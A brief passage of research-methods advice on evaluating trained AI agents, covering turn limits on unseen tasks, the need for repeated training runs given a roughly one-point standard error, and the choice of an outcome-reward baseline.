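Tests on unseen tasks should vary the turn limit as well as the situations, because Zhu and colleagues' agents looked much better when the limit was high.

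Each comparison also needs several training runs. With 274 test tasks and a success rate of 97%, the standard error from the choice of tasks alone is about one percentage point, and differences between runs add to it. If a developer can run only one control, it should be training with outcome rewards on the same total budget, because that is what the developer would otherwise use.
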